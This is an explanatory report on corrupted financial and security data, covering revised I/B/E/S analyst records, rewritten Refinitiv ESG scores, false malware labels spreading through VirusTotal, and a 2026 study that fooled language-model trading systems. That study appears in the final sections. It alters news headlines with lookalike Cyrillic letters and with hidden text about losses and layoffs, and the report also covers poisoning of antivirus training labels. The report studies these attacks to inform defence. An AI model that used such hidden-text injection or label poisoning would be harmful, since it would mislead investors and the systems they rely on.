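The first version of the study, from August 2006, made a more pointed accusation. Ljungqvist and colleagues compared only two tapes and reported nearly 20,000 missing analysts' names. They found that buy recommendations that later lost their analyst's name had performed up to 11.0% a year worse than other buys, which suggested that someone was hiding embarrassing advice. *Blog Spotlight* (2006) reprints the abstract and part of the conclusion, which left open whether the analysts were behind the changes. *Revisionist revisions at IBES* (2006) includes a statement from Thomson that the conclusions were "wrong" and that the researchers had used an incomplete data set. The researchers withdrew the paper after Thomson gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*.

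In November and December 2006, Thomson blamed the missing names on software glitches. In February 2007, the researchers released a broader version of their paper, which counted 54,729 changes of all four kinds among 280,463 records. One prominent broker had gained 234 old records, 91.5% of them sells, which multiplied its number of sell ratings by 20. A former Thomson executive told *Barron's* that overworked and inexperienced clerks maintained the data, and doubted that Thomson's checks could stop a concerted effort by Wall Street to improve its record. In a comment on *Analyst Back Dating Scandal*, a blog post about the paper, Thomson's director of media relations called the claims "baseless" and insisted that anyone who searched the files correctly would find all the supposedly missing data.

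Less than three months later, on 22 May 2007, Thomson began giving selected clients a different account under a confidentiality agreement. It acknowledged that it had accidentally added, dropped or altered tens of thousands of past recommendations. Ljungqvist and colleagues, who were allowed to summarise the guidance, describe a series of clerical errors.

Brokers word their ratings differently, so Thomson kept a table that translated each broker's wording into the five-point scale. When a broker changed its wording, for example from "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk would sometimes type the new wording over the old instead of adding a row. The next export could not translate the old wording, so all of that broker's past "market perform" ratings disappeared from clients' copies. In September 2001, all 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" ratings disappeared this way. Thomson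 restored them in November 2002, apparently without notifying subscribers, but did not find the cause until 2007.

An accident of this type can look deliberate, because it removes or restores one rating level at a time. All of a broker's sell ratings might go missing and then return together, which could account for the broker with 234 new records. Thomson also said it had mistakenly included, and later removed, ratings from eight quantitative research groups, whose software had to distribute ratings symmetrically across the scale. The averages support this explanation. A symmetrical set of ratings averages 3. The records that first appeared on the 2004 tape averaged 3.01 and those that disappeared from the next tape averaged 2.92, while the average for the whole database was never above 2.36.

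Thomson stored the analysts' names separately, in a table showing who had covered which company and when. It revised this table in 2003 while reconciling I/B/E/S with another database, and some old ratings no longer matched any analyst. That explains how names could disappear, but not why they disappeared more often from bold ratings and senior analysts' ratings, a pattern reported in early versions of the paper.

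Most of the alterations, by contrast, were intentional. Many brokers simplified their ratings after a 2003 settlement with US regulators over biased research, and some asked Thomson to convert their entire history to the new scale. Thomson attributed the vast majority of alterations to such requests and the rest to its own mistakes in carrying them out. It said these mistakes accounted for about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004. Analysts could also inspect their records on a Thomson website and ask for corrections. Thomson said that its staff reviewed every request, but Brad Barber, a finance professor at the University of California, Davis, told Barron's that the arrangement "can only lead to bias".

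The people whose performance the database measured could therefore ask for changes to it, but the study does not show that any of them did so to hide bad advice. The published version treats the errors as inadvertent and notes that vendors have little obvious reason to falsify their own history. But that explanation comes mostly from Thomson, which had earlier denied there was a problem. I/B/E/S is a proven case of corrupted historical data, but not of a deliberate attack. By September 2007, Thomson had removed the errors Ljungqvist and colleagues had identified, except for the conversions brokers had requested, and was planning an "as-was" version without those conversions.

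### Refinitiv's ESG scores

ESG scores rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as carbon emissions, working conditions and the independence of the board. Refinitiv, one of the main suppliers, took over the business from Thomson Reuters in 2018 and now belongs to LSEG. It combines 186 indicators into ten categories, then into separate environmental, social and governance scores, and finally into an overall score between 0 and 100.

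*Rewriting History II* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2020) compares Refinitiv's ESG scores for 2011 to 2017 as downloaded in September 2018 and again in September 2020. The two downloads had 29,828 firm-years (one company in one year) in common, and the overall score differed in every one. Refinitiv had lowered 87% of the overall scores and raised 13%. A later version of the study, *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021), reports a median change of −18% for the overall score, −44% for environmental, −16% for social and −7% for governance.

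The changes varied widely, so they also affected funds that only rank companies. When all firm-years are sorted into ten equal groups by overall score, 59% of firm-years change groups between the two downloads, and only 70% of the top group stays the same.

On 6 April 2020, Refinitiv changed its ESG scoring method and applied the new one to past years as well. It began to weight the indicators differently for each industry. Yes-or-no questions that a company left unanswered had counted as 0.5, halfway between a good and a bad answer, and Refinitiv now counted them as 0 to encourage disclosure. In a simplified case where a company gives the good answer to six questions out of ten and leaves four blank, its average drops from 0.8 to 0.6, although nothing about the company has changed.

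Both changes are defensible, and in the first version of their study Berg and colleagues took no position on which scores were better. The rewritten scores are a problem for a backtest because no investor in 2015 could have known the 2020 scores. Berg and colleagues tested whether the average of a company's environmental and social scores predicted its share return over a later 12-month period, after controlling for its size, debt, profits, industry, country and other characteristics. The regression coefficient was practically zero (0.001) with the scores downloaded in 2018, but 0.031 and statistically significant with the rewritten scores. By that second estimate, a company whose score was one standard deviation higher would have returned 0.94 percentage points more per year. Both regressions used the same share returns, so the apparent profit came entirely from the new scores.

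The contrast is imprecise. The coefficient of 0.031 has a t-statistic of 2.43, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 0.056, so the link could be weak even in the rewritten data. Berg and colleagues also report a t-statistic of 156 for the difference between the two coefficients, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty in each of them. The first version of the study found a similar contrast during the Covid-19 crash, when large and medium-sized US companies with high environmental and social scores did clearly better than others if the scores came from the 2020 download, but no better if they came from the 2018 one. This result is not fully independent evidence because it uses the same two downloads.

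Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since a vendor can attract more paying investors if its ESG scores seem to predict returns. In the rewriting, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to receive better environmental and social scores for that year. The governance scores showed no such pattern; their criteria are more settled and leave less room for judgement.

This resembles the earlier example of returns leaking into an archive of sentiment scores, but the evidence for deliberate tuning is circumstantial. The revised scores rose with returns in the same year, while the regression measures later returns. Berg and colleagues also found no connection between the revisions and each company's total return from 2014 to 2019, though one might have been expected if Refinitiv had simply favoured the winners. Hindsight could also have entered the scores unintentionally,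 because whoever chose the new industry weights in 2020 had lived through the 2010s and may have given more weight to the qualities of companies that had prospered.

### Refinitiv's reply and the smaller changes

Refinitiv rejected the criticism. In Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a spokesperson said that the company had discussed the new method with clients in formal meetings from 2019 and announced it in a press release on 15 April 2020, and called the claim that it had made the changes secretly "patently false". Refinitiv was right that it had announced the change of method, as both versions of the study say. The confusion probably comes partly from the press release from MIT Sloan (2022), Berg's business school, which gave the 18% fall as an example of unannounced changes.

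The spokesperson's statement did not address Refinitiv's unannounced changes. Berg and colleagues downloaded the same history on 9 February and 23 March 2021. Refinitiv did not change its method in those six weeks, but 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 were different. They also had a download from February 2020, before the new method. Of the 29,658 overall scores that appeared in both this download and the 2018 one, only 85 were the same. Some of the difference between the 2018 and 2020 scores may therefore be unrelated to the new method.

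Most of the changes in early 2021 were small, and at least 98% of the companies in the highest- and lowest-scoring groups stayed there. The underlying data had changed for only 6% of firm-years, so most of the changes arose when Refinitiv combined the data into scores. Berg and colleagues consider this consistent with a commercial motive, because outsiders can't easily check how the scores are calculated. But the scores rank companies against each other, so a few corrections could alter many scores. If a correction moves one company in a group of 100 from last place to first, the other 99 each drop a place.

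Individual companies' scores could still change a lot. The mining company Petropavlovsk's average score for 2011 to 2016 fell from 30.8 to 6.9 within the six weeks, during which Refinitiv deleted some of the underlying data. Refinitiv had told users in March 2020 that it would freeze scores once they were about three years old. In February 2021 it changed the rule to exempt the five most recent years from the freeze. Scores from 2011 should have been final under either rule.

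Some restatements probably made the data more accurate. Refinitiv's total for the direct carbon emissions of the companies in the study, over the same seven years, rose from 24.4 billion tonnes in November 2019 to 31.0 billion in February 2021, mainly because Refinitiv filled in missing figures. A buyer should use the newer total to measure how much these companies emitted, but needs the older figures, gaps included, to test an investment rule. In January 2021 Refinitiv began to offer point-in-time ESG data as an additional subscription.

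### Restatement in other data

Free data can change in the same way. The finance professor Kenneth French publishes the returns of standard groups of shares, such as small companies minus large ones. Researchers use these factor returns to judge whether a fund or trading rule has earned more than its risks explain. WRDS, which redistributes them, describes revisions as typically very small. But *Noisy Factors* (2026) compares the June versions from each year since 2005 and concludes that the changes are frequent, often substantial and large enough to affect the answers to basic questions in finance.

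A buyer's data can also change because a supplier to the vendor has made a correction, even if the vendor's own method has stayed the same. French calculates the factor returns from share data supplied by the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP). In 2014, CRSP finished filling in missing share counts from before 1947, which changed the early factor returns. *Rewriting CRSP History* (2026) covers CRSP's own history.

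In a 2026 working paper, Berg and three co-authors argue that a committee at MSCI, one of Refinitiv's main competitors in ESG ratings, overrides some of the rating changes MSCI's model produces. MIT Sloan (2026) summarises the suspected motive as a trade-off between accuracy and the cost to investors of reshuffling their portfolios. MSCI (2026) rejects the claim. It says that the researchers could not fully reconstruct its scores, that it discloses any committee adjustments and that clients can obtain the unadjusted scores. If the allegation is true, old downloads would not reveal the problem, because the committee acts before a rating reaches customers.

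News-sentiment vendors also restate their histories. RavenPack and Thomson Reuters did so openly when they changed their scoring methods. Thomson Reuters's clients could run the same backtest on the new scores and the old "as-was" scores to check whether later returns had leaked into the new ones.

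## False malware labels spread through shared antivirus feeds

A buyer who doubts one vendor's scores can compare them with another's, but this helps little if the second vendor copied the first. The clearest example is the antivirus industry, where companies could see each other's verdicts on suspicious files and some adopted them without checking.

### How the exchange worked

VirusTotal, a website started in 2004 and now owned by Google, lets anyone upload a suspicious file and read the verdicts of many antivirus products. In exchange, the antivirus companies receive new malware samples, according to VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016). In 2016 the site ran about 1.2 million files a day through some 60 products, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*, and companies paid for access to the files and results. *Measuring and Explaining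 the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) counts 76 products from 72 vendors.

These verdicts also serve as training labels. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they turned verdicts into labels, 82 counted how many products flagged a file, and 50 called a file malicious if a single product flagged it. Someone who trains a malware detector on such labels depends on outside firms with secret methods, much like a fund that trains a model on sentiment tags.

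Antivirus companies had two reasons to copy each other's labels. They faced tens of thousands of new malware variants a day, and the way magazines tested their products encouraged copying. *On the way to better testing*, published in 2010 by the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky, describes cheap tests that used hundreds of thousands of files. The testers could examine only some of these, so they classified the rest by the source's reputation and what other scanners had found. If several products wrongly flagged a harmless file, a product that correctly let it through lost points, so a company could improve its score by copying the mistake.

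Trend Micro's technology chief claimed in Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* that some smaller firms used VirusTotal's data in place of their own detection files. In May 2016 VirusTotal began to require every company that received its results to contribute its own scanner. It also reminded vendors not to copy each other's signatures, the patterns a product uses to recognise malware, without examining the files themselves.

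### Harmless files as bait

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malware and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files, adding a fake detection for ten of them and uploading all 20 several times over a few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Kaspersky presented the results to journalists in January 2010.

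The number 14 is a maximum, and ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) objects that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one product had merely called them "suspicious". Kaspersky thought that some detections came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules of thumb for spotting unfamiliar malware. The ten files without a fake detection could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky's account gives no results for them. The experiment is good evidence of copying but doesn't measure how common it was.

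ESET, a rival, also mentions a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program made with the same compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable file). If the fake detections caused this, the products had learned a false rule and applied it to files outside the experiment. The two companies soon settled their argument and agreed in a joint statement, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, that false verdicts can pass from vendor to vendor and seriously bias comparative tests.

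An accident a few weeks after Kaspersky's presentation left clearer evidence. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* describes a harmless program that Panda, another antivirus company, released in March 2010 to let customers test their connection to its servers. Panda's own product flagged the program on purpose. On 20 March Kaspersky began to flag it too, as a variant of Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. By mid-May, 14 other products in Panda's list called it Bredolab, and two of them used Kaspersky's exact variant code, "djl". Many products might have flagged the file through independent mistakes, but they are very unlikely to have given it the same wrong name that way. Kaspersky had withdrawn its signature by early June.

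Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, says it ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said openly that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and about half of all products did so a week later, though Dr.Web never flagged them. The first seven may have reacted to the modifications, but the later spread suggests copying. Sharov was recalling the test more than three years after it took place.

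### Doctored files from an unknown source

The experiments used files that nobody needed, but by 2012 someone was targeting software that people used. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) gives his company's account in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. In November 2012, the company's products wrongly blocked files belonging to the Steam games service, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Over the previous several months, the company had received several dozen slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and other channels. Someone had added malicious code to the copies, so Kaspersky's system stored them as malware. When the owners of the real programs released updates, the system blocked them because they resembled the stored files.

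The updates were clean, but the attacker had corrupted the examples the system compared them with. This makes the attack closer to data poisoning than to input manipulation, even if the system only matched files against a database. The harm appeared months after the corruption, when a third party made an ordinary change.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus products wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct the mistakes. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) traces them to the previous day, when Microsoft's automated systems took in hundreds of clean files to which someone had added fragments of antivirus detection patterns.

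*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, by the same two Microsoft researchers (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), reports that many vendors shared the roughly 300 doctored files and created signatures for them. One of Microsoft's partners flagged a clean file because of a copied signature. About 2,000 junk files arrived from late April onward, and many vendors shared and flagged these too. Two of the junk files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a testing laboratory that selected its samples but ultimately trusted the vendors who supplied them. A product could lose points in that test for not flagging junk files.

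Other companies had similar experiences. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year for about four years, the last in early 2013, and Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers. Both accounts come from a Reuters investigation, which iTnews also published as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals: Ex-employees*.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

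In August 2015, Reuters reported that two unnamed former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking rivals' products into flagging clean files for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013. They said that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he believed were copying his software.

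They described adding bad code to a common program and sending it anonymously to VirusTotal, a technique that resembles what Microsoft and Kaspersky each reported. But they declined to give details of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft.

Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its 2010 experiment, which it had made public, was a one-time test with harmless files, and that it was also a victim of the 2012 attacks. When Reuters asked about emails obtained from anonymous sources, Kaspersky (2015) questioned in a second statement whether they were genuine and repeated its denial. According to Eugene Kaspersky, leading companies met in 2013 to discuss the attacks and considered two suspects, another antivirus vendor and a malware writer trying to avoid detection, but reached no conclusion. Avast's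 chief operating officer suspected that malware writers were having fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, though a competitor, also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies.

The doctored files and the damage they caused are well documented, particularly by Microsoft. The claim that Kaspersky made the files rests on two anonymous sources and remains unproven.

### Why agreement can mislead

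Suppose each of five vendors wrongly flags 5% of harmless files. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five flag a given harmless file is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 1 in 20.

Even occasional copying destroys most of the benefit of independence. If all five take their verdict from one source on 10% of files and judge the rest independently, the chance of a unanimous false alarm is

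0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.005

This is 1 in 200, about 16,000 times the chance with fully independent vendors. The effect on training labels depends on how many votes the user requires:

| Rule for labelling a file malicious | Harmless files mislabelled, independent vendors | Same, one shared source for 10% of files | Same, one shared source for all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five flags it | 22.6% | 20.9% | 5% |
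| At least three flag it | 0.12% | 0.60% | 5% |
| All five flag it | 0.00003% | 0.50% | 5% |

When five vendors copy their labels from one source, users who accept a single vote get fewer false labels, because there is one chance of an error instead of five. Users who wait for all five to agree get more false labels. Suppose that 10% of files are malware, and that each vendor detects 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of clean files. If the vendors are independent, about 1 in 275,000 unanimous alarms is false. If they all copy one source, the share is 0.045/(0.095 + 0.045), or 32%. An attacker also needs to fool only that source to fool all five vendors.

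Real antivirus products fall between these extremes. Zhu and colleagues submitted 14,423 files to VirusTotal every day for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 products. In one group of six, which included ESET and Bitdefender, pairs of products gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts for 98% of the files on average. Some of this agreement is expected, because about half of the files had no detections on the first day. But in examples from the group, the products also changed their verdicts on the same days.

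Some products also tended to change a verdict within a week after another product had made the same change. They may have copied the other product, or both may have reacted to the same new information. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) says the study determined that label copying is widespread, but the timing alone cannot prove this. *ClarAVy* (2025) lists other reasons for related verdicts, including common ownership and licences to use another company's scanner. The ClarAVy tool combines antivirus labels and counts matching results from related products as one vote.

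Products can make the same mistake without copying each other or sharing a scanner. Zhu and colleagues took two harmless programs and scrambled their code, as software makers do to protect trade secrets and malware writers do to escape detection. About three quarters of the products flagged at least some of the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them, apparently because they treated the scrambling itself as a sign of malware. When the test set mixed such files with real malware, users had to require agreement from 45 to 55 of the 65 products for 95% of the alarms to be correct, and doing so caught only about half of the malware.

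### The VirusTotal case in MITRE's catalogue

*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning" by an unknown attacker. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar and they all had the same compilation time, because the uploader had used a program to generate variants of a single original.

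Some of the variants would not run, but vendors still classified them as that ransomware family. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces steps from the ATLAS record, adds that most would not run and that the variants poisoned the data machine-learning models use to identify the family. ATLAS lists no public references for the case, and neither record gives a measured change in any model's performance. The labels were only partly false, since the files derived from real ransomware. The case is better evidence that someone contaminated a shared source of training data than that a particular model failed as a result.

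Two experiments have tested that last step. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) shows that antivirus products can falsely label harmless Android apps as malware, and that these labels mislead models trained on them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports successful attacks on chosen files when Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. It also tests labels combined from 13 antivirus products.

### From malware to market news

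Sentiment vendors have less opportunity to copy each other than antivirus companies do. VirusTotal shows antivirus companies their rivals' verdicts on the same file, but sentiment scores go to paying subscribers, often under licences that restrict redistribution. The antivirus experiments are not evidence that sentiment vendors copy each other.

Sentiment vendors read many of the same news sources. A false press release like the one about Emulex could reach all of them, and each could score it correctly as written. If 1% of stories are false at the source and every vendor scores them as written, all the vendors will be wrong on those stories, however many a buyer consults. If each vendor's total error rate is 5% and its other errors are independent, five vendors will all be wrong on about 1 in 100 stories.

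Vendors are less likely to share errors that arise in their own software. RavenPack's software linked the SPS Commerce release to NetSuite, and a vendor that matches names differently might not have. But vendors with similar methods can still make similar mistakes, as the antivirus products did with scrambled code. For example, a company that avoids the negative words on Loughran and McDonald's list could improve its score with several vendors at once.

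The incentive to agree could also exist in finance. If a fund judges a new vendor by how closely its scores match those of an established one, the new vendor gains by reproducing the older vendor's errors. These errors would also be harder to expose than a false malware label, because an analyst can run a file and see whether it locks anything but has no such test for a sentiment tag. The later share return is only a noisy check, and subscribers' own trades can distort it.

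## News headlines altered before they are scored: a 2026 trading experiment

False stories can move prices within minutes. Two examples are a press release about Emulex and a tweet about the White House.

### Emulex and the Associated Press

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, borrowed 3,000 Emulex shares and sold them at about $80, betting that the price would fall. It rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. According to a complaint by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), he then posed as a representative of Emulex and emailed Internet Wire a press release saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned and that a reported profit would become a loss. Internet Wire published it at 9:30 on 25 August, and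 at 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. In the next 16 minutes the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq then halted trading, and the shares closed at $105.75.

Jakob made more than $241,000 from the hoax. A judge later sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). Neither document mentions automated trading. The release had been out for 43 minutes before the fall the SEC describes, so software reading Internet Wire directly probably played little part in it.

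On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes, a loss of $136.5 billion, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). The index recovered about as quickly.

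Nobody has established how much of this fall was due to computers. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, quotes Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who thought that humans made the first trades. High-frequency trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds. Hunsader believed that algorithms then joined the selling, and that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. Chilton (2013), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, wrote in *Meltdown Moments* that high-frequency traders had probably profited from both the fall and the recovery, but gave no evidence. The regulator was examining 28 futures contracts over a five-minute period, according to The Hill's *Markets watchdog*. Karppi and Crawford (2016) argue in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the speed of the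 event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causes hard to identify.

A story can also mislead just because it is old. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online, and investors mistook it for current news. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) report in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* that the shares fell by up to 76% within minutes and closed 11.2% lower, even though the mistake was known by then.

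The study of RavenPack's mistaken scores provides better evidence of automated trading on news. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found signs that high-frequency traders use such scores to bet on individual companies. The scores had the greatest effect on the market when they came from press releases, which software can interpret more easily than other articles.

### A fund that reads headlines

In a January 2026 study, Rizvani and colleagues altered real headlines in ways a human reader would not notice and calculated how much a simulated fund lost. In the earlier cases of false reports about Emulex and the White House, human readers saw the same words as the software did.

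The fund started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks, including Nvidia, Tesla and JPMorgan, from February 2024 to April 2025. It made at most one decision per stock per day, in four steps:

1. A neural network read the last 50 days of prices and trading volumes and forecast the next day's price. Its training data ended in December 2023.
2. A language model matched each headline from Refinitiv to one of the ten companies, or to none.
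3. FinBERT, a language model trained to classify financial text, gave each headline a sentiment between −1 and +1. The system averaged the scores for each company and day, and then averaged the last seven days.
4. The system added up the forecast price change and the seven-day sentiment, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If the total was above a threshold it bought, if it was equally far below zero it sold short, and otherwise it held cash. Orders went through at the next morning's opening price.

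After trading costs, the fund earned 7.9% over the 14 months with price forecasts alone and 19.22% with sentiment included.

The attacker knows one of the ten stocks and alters the headlines about that company on one day. One method replaces letters in the company's name with lookalikes from another alphabet. The Cyrillic А looks the same as the Latin A, but computers store it under a different code. The software may therefore not recognise the name, in which case the headline's score isn't assigned to the company. The other method adds a short phrase about losses and layoffs, formatted so that web browsers don't display it. Software that reads the page's code scores the hidden phrase together with the visible headline.

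Rizvani and colleagues tried each method on every stock and every day with at least one headline, which took about 8,000 simulations. Each simulation covered the full 14 months, with only one company's headlines altered on one day.

On 1 August 2024, for example, the system matched eight of the nine original headlines about Nvidia to the company, but none of the versions with lookalike letters. The hidden phrase made all nine scores negative and lowered their average from about +0.50 to −0.89. Averaging over seven days reduces this change to about 0.2 but makes it last seven days. That is still a large change in this system, because if the two weights were equal, it would count as much as a change of 20 percentage points in the price forecast.

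### What the altered headlines cost

The system failed to match 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1%) when they contained lookalike letters. Some of these failures would have happened without the attack, because the system matched only about 90% of the unaltered headlines. Rizvani and colleagues also say they checked about 7,000 matches by hand and found no mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the 90%. The hidden phrase turned positive sentiment negative in 65.6% of headlines.

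The lookalike letters lowered the fund's return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or about $36,700, and the hidden phrase lowered it by an average of 3.18 points. The fund usually remained profitable, so its owners would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. The worst result was a drop of 17.7 points, when the attacker altered headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Altering headlines about Nvidia one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. An attacker could not have known in advance which day would do the most damage, or whether the change would help the fund.

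These returns are cumulative over 14 months, although the study's abstract and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, call them annual. At annual rates, the worst loss is about 15 points and the average loss from lookalike letters is about 3.1 points.

### How one changed trade affects the others

A fund that misses a purchase has more cash the next day, so it may buy something else, which changes what it can afford the day after. Rizvani and colleagues describe this cascade, but they compare each attacked run only with the run without an attack. To separate the effect of the manipulation from that of the cascade, they would also need runs in which the fund changes one decision at random, for example by skipping a purchase. If those runs also lost about 3.5 points on average, the experiment would mainly have measured how sensitive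 this fund is to any disturbance.

Several of the experiment's results suggest that the fund is very sensitive to missing headlines. Using headlines raised its return by 11.3 points. Losing one day of headlines about one company lowered its return by an average of 3.67 points, about a third of that benefit, even though the fund had thousands of other headlines. In the worst case, losing one day of Tesla headlines left the fund with a return of 1.5%, below the 7.9% it earned without any news. One day of Tesla headlines can hardly be worth more than all the headlines together, so most of that loss probably came from later trades.

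Both attacks also had the same worst case, in which they targeted Tesla on the same day and caused the same loss. The lookalike letters removed Tesla's score, and the hidden phrase lowered it. Perhaps both prevented the same purchase, and the two runs then continued in the same way. The days with the worst and best results were consecutive and fell in the first month of the simulation, which left more than a year for differences to build up.

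With lookalike letters, the average change was −3.67 points and the average absolute change was 4.46 points, so total losses were about ten times total gains. One might expect the two to balance if the later trades were purely a matter of luck. Either the altered headlines did real harm, or the run without an attack was unusually lucky and almost any disturbance would have made it worse. Thousands of simulations can't distinguish between these explanations, because they are all variations on one run through the same 14 months of prices.

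The owner loses the same amount in either case, but the best remedy differs. If any changed decision costs 3.5 points, an honest mistake like RavenPack's false NetSuite tag would do as much harm as an attack. The owner should then make the fund less sensitive, perhaps with smaller positions, before paying for protection against hackers.

### Other language models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other language models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. FinGPT and FinLLaMA are designed for finance, and the others are general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google.

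| Language model | Return without attack | Lookalike letters: fall in correctly matched headlines (points) | Lookalike letters: days affected | Hidden phrase: headlines with reversed sentiment | Hidden phrase: days affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 16.8% | 8.32 | 8.3% | 40.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 44.50 | 44.5% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 48.59 | 48.6% | 86.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 58.73 | 58.7% | 80.7% | 61.0% |
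| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 58.93 | 58.9% | 45.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 75.28 | 75.3% | 46.0% | 76.1% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 79.22 | 79.2% | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 79.70 | 79.7% | 85.0% | 80.6% |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 80.41 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 89.14 | 100.0% | 65.6% | 77.3% |

O3 handled lookalike letters best, still matching 88.4% of headlines correctly, compared with 96.7% before the attack. But the hidden phrase reversed 40% of its scores and raised its confidence, so a buyer that checks only for low-confidence scores could miss this attack.

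The results for single headlines do not depend on the trading simulation. The figures for "days affected", the share of attacked days on which the fund's results changed, are harder to trust. For each of the nine additional models, the share of days affected by lookalike letters is the same, after rounding, as the fall in correctly matched headlines. The two figures should not agree for all nine models, because a day can have several headlines and a wrong match doesn't necessarily change a trade.

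The figures for the hidden phrase are also odd. The phrase reversed 40% of O3's scores and 46% of GPT-4o-mini's, but supposedly affected 9% of days with O3 and 76% with GPT-4o-mini. The shares of days affected closely follow those for lookalike letters, even though the models reacted quite differently to the two attacks. The reported losses for the nine models, which average between 0.5 and 4.1 points, may therefore not come from separate simulations of each attack.

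Rizvani and colleagues conclude that the models that earn the most without an attack are the most vulnerable. Returns without an attack range from 15.2% to 19.5%, a gap of 4.3 points. With FinBERT, altering one company's headlines for one day moved the return by an average of 4.46 points, up or down. A single trade could therefore produce a gap that large between two models, so the gap is weak evidence that one of them is more profitable.

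### How realistic the attack is

In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 83 people in financial technology, and 27 replied, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Nineteen said AI was at least somewhat commonly used in their industry for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine thought it very realistic. The question covered all manipulated news, including hoaxes like Jakob's, so the answers are not evidence that lookalike letters or hidden phrases are a practical threat. The sample is also small, and Rizvani and colleagues do not generalise from it.

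Sixteen of the 27 respondents said that data vendors prepare the news used in their trading models. In the simulation, the altered text reached the fund without cleaning. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside a vendor very unlikely, but an honest vendor can still collect an article someone else has altered. They don't know whether vendors such as Refinitiv clean their text. If a sentiment vendor scored an altered headline, every subscriber would receive the false score.

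### When a false score becomes training data

Rizvani and colleagues trained all the models before the simulated attacks and did not retrain them, so their attack is input manipulation. As with the NetSuite tag, it becomes poisoning only if someone stores the false score and trains a new model on it. The hidden phrase would leave a false score in the table, while the lookalike letters would leave no score, which would do little harm unless the buyer's software fills in missing scores with a neutral one.

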